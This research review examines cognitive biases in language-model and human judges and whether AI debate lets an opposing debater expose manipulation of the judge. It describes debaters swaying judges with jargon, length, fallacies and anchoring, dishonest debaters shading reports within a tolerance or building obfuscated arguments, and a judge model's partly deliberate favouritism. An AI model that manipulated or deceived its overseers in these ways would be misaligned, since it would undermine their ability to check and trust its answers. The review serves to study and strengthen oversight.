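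The models differed most clearly from people on hindsight. Jhang described a situation, revealed what happened next, and told the model to set this aside and estimate the outcome's probability from the situation alone. In four of the six configurations, the models gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they had not known it. Fischhoff's students, given much the same instruction, had put it about 9 points too high. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were about 4 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside, which would fit a small overcorrection. Jhang does not claim to know the cause. The dataset is public, so the models may have seen the situations during training.

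Asking the models for five estimates instead of one made no confirmed difference to the influence of defaults either. Even with a single estimate, the models' ratings of an option usually shifted little when the prompt explained that it was the status quo only because of a random draw. Their ratings shifted much more after informed advice. On this task, the models seem to have separated useful information from noise fairly well without a warning, though the small shift does not prove that the default had no effect.

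### Repetition and wording

Repeating a statement makes some models, but not all, rate it as truer. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), four small models acted as social media users scrolling through five short feeds. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated its truth from 1 to 7, along with that of three new statements. Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements about one point truer than new ones. Llama 3.1 8B rated them a tenth of a point truer, and GPT-5-nano showed no significant difference.

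Qwen also rated the repeated statements as more important, by a slightly larger margin, so it may have favoured familiar statements in general rather than treating repetition as a sign of truth. The choice of other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself. None of the models received a warning, so the experiment did not test whether naming repetition in the prompt would help.

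Repetition can also affect a model during training. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases that covers repetition and framing, cites evidence that models express high confidence in false information they saw often in training. A user cannot remove that repetition by editing the prompt.

Wording can change models' answers substantially. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study of moral decisions by Cheung and others, in which a change of framing shifted models' answers by 45% and people's by 5%. They also cite work in which agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% depending on whom the prompt named as its source. One of Jhang's later experiments gave models either the success rates of two groups or the matching failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. The gap between the answers to the two wordings was 3.9 percentage points wider when models had to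 give a weight for each of several estimates than when they gave only the estimates. The gap is an error because this task has a correct answer, unlike the disease problem, where either choice is defensible.

No claim is retracted in any of these experiments. The compliance test comes closest, but there the judge was warned to disregard the earlier label, without being told that the label was wrong.

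### Running the judge again without the influence

Christian and Mazor had more success when they replaced warnings with a tool that let each model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy received the case without race and gender, or without any sign of which party was the user, and returned its answer to the original model. When the researchers wrote the edited prompt themselves, both models mostly adopted the copy's decision. Their decisions on loans and promotions came closer to the blind decisions than under any instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared.

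Some favouritism survived in the disputes because the models did not defer evenly to the copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this as a sign that some of the bias is deliberate. Using the copy's verdict directly would be simpler and would prevent the model that has seen the influence from overriding it.

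The models were less reliable when left to do the blinding themselves. Even when the prompt told them to ignore race and gender, they used the tool in at most about a third of cases. Qwen's edited prompts usually removed the explicit mention of gender but often kept "he" or "she". When a model was asked to rewrite the case without the details and then judge only the rewritten version in the same conversation, its decisions were still far from the blind ones. The biasing details have to be absent from the conversation altogether. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise conclude that leaving irrelevant old scores out of the prompt is the most direct safeguard.

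### A bias that nobody has named

The tests above mostly tell the judge which bias to look for, but in practice a judge might face an influence that nobody has thought of. The best evidence on this comes from Yin and colleagues, who repeated self-critique with Claude Opus 4.6 without telling it which bias applied. One version asked whether "any systematic bias" had affected the verdict, and another described all seven biases.

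| Bias | Plain prompt | Bias named in the critique | All seven described | Any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 93.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of cases in which the judge chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, and "sentiment" is a preference for answers with a positive tone. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that general self-critique is nearly as effective as the specific kind holds for position and tone. For length and authority, the general version achieved only about a sixth and a third of the specific version's gain, and across all seven biases a little over half. Describing all seven biases to the judge recovered nearly the whole gain on length and all of it on authority, so the judge does not need to be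 told which bias is present as long as the description includes that bias.

The results for their trained critic show a risk of relying on such a list. The critic was trained on four biases. On three new ones, verdicts were worse with the critic than with the plain prompt in five of nine combinations of judge and bias. The critic also made all three judges less consistent about position, one of the four biases it was trained on.

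Even the general prompt was tested only on biases that researchers had already described in print and then planted in the answers. Yin and colleagues suspect that the models learned about cognitive biases in training and need only a reminder to apply this knowledge. If so, a reminder should help much less against an influence that nobody has written about, and success against seven known biases is little evidence of how well it would work there.

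Rerunning a language model judge with a changed prompt could reveal an influence that no psychologist has described, as long as it is in the prompt and someone thinks to vary it. The tester can swap the order of the answers, delete a sentence or restate a figure, then see whether the verdict changes. But deleting a good argument can also change the verdict, so after measuring how much a sentence affected the verdict, a person still has to decide whether it should have.

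## Whether an opposing AI debater can expose such influence

In AI debate, the opposing debater is supposed to notice which sentences mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an argument about where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact they had overlooked, so bad advice should not mislead them for long. This is the intuition behind the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

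"AI safety via debate" also argues that if one debater tried to talk the judge into something dangerous, the other could win "by pointing out the malicious attempt", and that a limit on the length of each statement should make the manipulation slow enough to catch. This assumes that pointing out manipulation undoes its effect. A judge who learns about the express passport service has no reason left to reject Bali, but the students in Wilson and colleagues' study still gave estimates that were too high after learning about the anchor.

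The type of question probably matters too. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a persuasive falsehood may beat the right answer when two systems debate which restaurant to visit, or which of two immigration policies is better for society.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked psychologists and others to test debate on people. They thought debate could lead biased judges to unbiased verdicts if the judges were willing to adjust when someone revealed the bias, but could make judges more biased if they welcomed statements that fit their biases. Their intuition was that debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Because language models could not yet hold a real debate, they proposed using human debaters, and they wanted some of the tasks to involve known biases.

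One proposal builds on a study that sent employers about 5,000 CVs with either White-sounding or African-American-sounding names and found that the name affected who got a reply. In a debate about whether to call a candidate back, an argument that relied on the name might sound obviously racist, and at least some judges would reject it. That bias is easy to describe and most people are ashamed of it, but few are ashamed of being influenced by a number or by the order of two speeches.

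### What exposure requires

To expose an influence, the opponent has to notice it and describe it to the judge. To remove its effect, the judge then has to accept the description, know how far the influence moved them, and correct their verdict by that much. If any step fails, some of the influence will probably remain.

The curse of knowledge may prevent the opposing debater from noticing what misled the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson picked the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't realise this, so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which solved the problem. An AI debater may be better than a human expert at noticing such misunderstandings if its training shows it how thousands of judges voted. But it would learn which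 replies win, which is not quite the same as learning what misled the judge.

Influence is hard to describe when no single sentence is at fault. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. The judge checks a challenged report and rules against it only if it is wrong by more than a fixed margin. A debater can therefore shade every report slightly in the same direction and still win by staying within the margin each time. In the paper's example, the shading gives the judge information about a matter the debate was not supposed to address, and the total amount grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

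Their remedy is to let the opponent challenge a consistent pattern over several rounds as well as a single report, which gives the judge more to check. The result concerns an idealised judge and hidden information, not persuasion, but a human judge may face a similar problem. If a debater always puts the facts that help its side first and describes them more vividly, the opponent can't call any statement false, and will seem petty for objecting to one choice of words.

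An opposing debater can struggle to locate even an outright falsehood. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated" arguments, which a dishonest debater constructs so that the opponent can only guess which step is wrong. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge a specific error.

The judge also has to believe the opponent. In nearly all the experiments on warnings, an experimenter with no stake in the answer gave the warning. A debater who accuses its rival of manipulation wins if the judge agrees, so the judge has good reason to be sceptical. Judges may also deny that the trick worked on them, because of the bias blind spot. But an opponent can give a much more specific warning than most. It can quote the sentence, restate it in the opposite terms and let the judge compare the two. Most of Frisch's students, for example,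 accepted that the two versions of the disease problem matched.

In experiments, people have done worst at the last two steps, knowing the size of the effect and correcting for it. Accurate warnings about an ID number still left between half and three-quarters of its anchoring effect, and a detailed description of hindsight bias did not reduce the bias at all. Warnings worked better against repetition, and better still against a retracted claim when they explained how such claims continue to influence people. People seem to correct best when they can identify a particular claim and leave it out, and worst when they have to subtract an unknown amount from a number. An AI debater could in principle estimate that amount by running a simulated judge with and without the offending sentence, but it is unclear whether a real judge would trust an opponent's estimate.

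### Detective debates with one manipulated side

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), in which Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had language models argue over who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. The two suspects in each story were the culprit and the innocent character whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One side accuses a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

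In each six-turn debate, both sides told the story using facts that suited them, then made their accusations, then gave rebuttals. Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four tactics, sometimes for the side that was right and sometimes for the side that was wrong. They wrote two versions for each combination of story, tactic and side, which gave 64 manipulated debates.

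The study recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a simple question about the story or read implausibly fast. Each person read one debate, but not the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
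|---|---|---|---|
| "Anchoring" | Kept returning to one fact from its opening and measured everything else against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used an error such as a false dilemma or a distortion of the other side's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
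| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together, the tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them. No single tactic had a significant effect, which is unsurprising with about 75 people per tactic. The study also could not show whether some tactics worked better than others.

The average of 8.6 points combines different results for the two speakers. When the first speaker used a tactic, 66.9% of people chose that speaker, and 49.7% did when the second speaker used one. The 8.6 points are half the gap between these figures. But in the plain debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker. Compared with those debates, the tactics gained the second speaker about 21 points and lost the first speaker about four. This may be chance, since only 72 people read a plain debate, or the first speaker may already have had most of the votes it could win. Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes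 that a tactic helps both sides equally.

The judges were also barely better than chance at finding the culprit. They were right about 52% of the time overall and about 51% of the time in the plain debates. Arguing for the truth gave debaters almost no advantage even when no one used a tactic, and people who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway than people with good evidence.

### Who noticed the tactics

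After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side had done it. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. These reports are nearly useless for detecting manipulation. If half of all debates were manipulated, a report of bias would raise the probability that a given debate was manipulated from 50% to about 53%.

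Only 88 people, or 30%, correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 33 identified the tactic. The 88 chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who had read a manipulated debate. If the tactic had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, so the 88 appear to have corrected for it completely.

The order of the questions makes this hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting people on their guard. People who have just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had corrected anything. Those who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit than the rest (52% against 51%). People who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate followed it as often as people who were not.

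### What the detective study did not test

The paper's title says that cognitive biases compromise AI debate, but the experiment gave the opponent no chance to point out the biased tactics, which is how debate is supposed to protect the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns to add jargon, a fallacy or extra length, but kept the other side's turns from the plain version, so the opponent never commented on these changes. The study therefore has a control group and an unwarned group but no warned group, and its results can't be used to calculate how much of a tactic's effect would remain after an opponent pointed it out.

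The tactics also differ from the influences in most psychology experiments. Liu and colleagues use "anchoring" to mean where a debater places a fact, which involves no arbitrary number, and good lawyers also return to their best evidence. The longer arguments included an additional reason from the story, so judges who found them more convincing may have been responding to evidence. Fallacies are mistakes in reasoning, which an opponent can refute in the ordinary way. Of the four tactics, jargon comes closest to influencing a judge without making a claim.

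Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the general effect of these tactics. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works on its judge, and could try far more versions, so the selection may make the test a more realistic model of training.

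### What a live opponent adds

In some early experiments with human judges, reading debates of one or two turns about long texts did not make people significantly more accurate, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). That paper's own experiment let debaters write freely and quote evidence, and let judges take part. Liu and colleagues cite it, along with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that debate can help judges who lack expertise or information. If the claim in the second title holds generally, persuasive skill helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

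Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work. In the debate format, the judge heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds and could question either. In the other format, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. Each format had 448 sessions.

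| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The abstract reports a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, but this is the difference in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser, and about half of it comes from the adviser making those judges less accurate.

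An opponent's contribution is clearest in the sessions where the adviser was wrong. When Rahman and colleagues' figures for these sessions are combined, judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Every debate also included a system arguing for the wrong answer, but an opponent replied to it, and accuracy rose to 70%. Judges were also less overconfident after a debate.

These results support the claim that refuting a falsehood can be easier than defending it. The debaters could cite reference sources against each other, so an opponent had something to refute. The results are much weaker evidence about wording, length or order, because the researchers did not vary these or ask whether either debater had pointed them out. The study therefore doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues', since opponents can be good at defeating false claims but poor at defeating influences that don't depend on a claim.

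Debate was still less effective when judges held strong prior opinions. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, it changed the minds of 62% with low confidence and 33% with high confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest selecting better judges or taking a majority vote, but a vote would not remove a bias that the judges share.

### Offsetting an influence without exposing it

An opposing debater can counter such influence without convincing the judge that they have been influenced. If its rival mentions a high number, it can mention a low one, and if its rival talks about survivors, it can talk about deaths. It can also ask the judge for a reason why the rival's figure might be wrong. All three approaches have worked at least partly in experiments. GPT-4 returned to its original forecasts when one prediction lay above them and another below, competing descriptions reduced framing effects,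 and reasons against an anchor reduced its effect.

Offsetting an influence with an opposite one avoids the weakest steps in exposing it. The judge need not accept an accusation from an interested party, admit to a bias or estimate its size. The opponent must estimate the size instead, and it can push too little or too far, as people do when they correct for their own biases. A debater rewarded for winning also has no incentive to stop where the two influences cancel.

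Some ways of offsetting an opponent's influence are more honest than others. Restating a survival rate as a death rate adds a true description, and citing the typical award in similar cases gives the judge a number they should know. But a debater who answers an absurdly high figure with an absurdly low one is manipulating the judge as much as its opponent is. If that is the most effective reply, training will reward it, and both systems will learn to manipulate.

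In Liu and colleagues' study, persuasive tactics helped whichever side used them, but no debate had tactics on both sides. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might roughly cancel and leave the evidence to decide. But the tactics could also distract judges from the evidence and make verdicts more random. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who expects to lose gains from randomness, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight in the hope of getting lucky. If debate works at all, the debater with the false answer will expect to lose more often. They suggest that the judge award a graded score instead of a win or a loss, so that a debater has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score.

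Offsetting a frame also depends on the opponent having one of similar strength. Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame beat a weak one even when people heard both, and the honest side will not always have the stronger frame.

### Rules that remove the means of influence

Whoever runs the debate can also prevent some tactics, so the judge doesn't have to correct for them. Irving and Askell ask whether people judge debates better when debaters must stick to calm, factual statements, and acknowledge that this restriction could instead make people judge worse. They were proposing research and reported no results.

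A fixed length is the simplest such rule. It would stop a debater from seeming thorough by writing more, though a debater could still fit in an extra reason. It would also disadvantage whichever side needs more room, which may be the honest one, since correcting a short misleading claim can take many words.

Rules can handicap the honest side in less obvious ways. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. The debaters took turns revealing up to six pixels in total and could not lie about them. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Most of the liar's wins came from claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues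 think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not show that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

Another option is for a separate model to rewrite both sides' arguments in plain, uniform language before the judge reads them. This should remove jargon and differences in tone. It would not remove fallacies or a one-sided choice of facts. Some facts have no neutral wording, so the rewriter would have to present them both ways, for example by giving both the survival rate and the death rate. The rewriter's own habits of wording would also shape what the judge reads in every debate, with no opponent to object to them.

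Debates may need a rule about speaking order. Liu and colleagues' judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second, a larger gap than any tactic produced. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to order, but they never swapped the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from the stories. Some of it may still be due to order, because readers of the puzzle website found two of the culprits about equally obvious, yet debate judges identified the one whose accuser spoke first 72% of the time and the other 51%.

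Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or hold two debates with the order reversed and have the judge compare them, which doubles the judge's work. Choosing the order at random takes less work. It would not make any single verdict more accurate, but debaters could not learn to exploit the order because they would not control it.

Exposing a manipulative tactic could also work if judges penalized the debater for it, even without correcting for its influence on them. According to Michael and colleagues, judges in Irving and colleagues' original proposal automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. If judges did the same for manipulative tactics, they would not need to know how far a tactic had moved them, and debaters might stop using tactics that opponents often catch.

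Accusing the other side could itself become a tactic. Judges would have to tell justified accusations from false ones, and Liu and colleagues' participants reported bias almost as often when it was absent as when it was present. A rule against jargon could also punish a debater for using a necessary technical term. The penalty would be safest for tactics that the judge can verify in the text, such as quoting a survival rate while omitting a much more relevant figure, and least safe for matters of emphasis.

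### An experiment that would decide the matter

Adding a few groups to Liu and colleagues' design would be enough to test whether an opposing debater can expose such influence. Researchers would write debates on questions with known answers, have one side use a persuasive tactic, and vary only how the opponent responds to it.

| Tactic | What the opponent does | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
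| None | Argues its case | Control |
| One side uses it | Argues its case and ignores the tactic | Measures the tactic's full effect |
| One side uses it | Names the tactic and explains how it works | Measures what is left after exposure |
| One side uses it | Offsets the tactic without naming it | Measures what is left after offsetting |
| None | Accuses the other side of using it | Measures the harm of a false accusation |

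The opponent's replies should be equally long in every group, or the effect of exposing the tactic could not be separated from the effect of a longer reply. The tactic should help the true answer in half the debates and the false one in the other half. The test should use dozens of stories instead of four, chosen so that judges of the plain debates do clearly better than chance, and each story should appear with both speaking orders. The tactics should include an arbitrary number or a reworded statistic, because warnings against these have been studied longest. Judges could give a probability after every turn, which would show when the tactic moved them and whether the reply moved them back. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion during a debate, to check whether it settles down.

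The experiment would have to be large. An effect of 8.6 points means that about 59% of judges choose the side with the tactic, instead of the 50% expected if it did nothing. If naming the tactic removed the whole effect, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 520 judges per group. If naming it removed half the effect, the experiment would need about 2,100 per group. Liu and colleagues had 297 judges of manipulated debates in total. With groups of that size, a study would probably find no significant difference even if naming the tactic halved its effect. Recording judges' probabilities instead of their votes would reduce the numbers somewhat, because probabilities would be less noisy.

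This would show whether exposure helps a judge with tactics that researchers have chosen, but debaters in training will look for others. Irving and Askell stress that an experiment has to find the winning strategy, because an honest debater may beat an unpractised liar but lose to a skilled one. Researchers could therefore train pairs of debaters against the same kind of judge, letting debaters call out their opponent's manipulation in some pairs but not in others. They would then compare how often debaters in each group still used tactics that sway judges without giving them evidence, and how often the judges reached the right answer.
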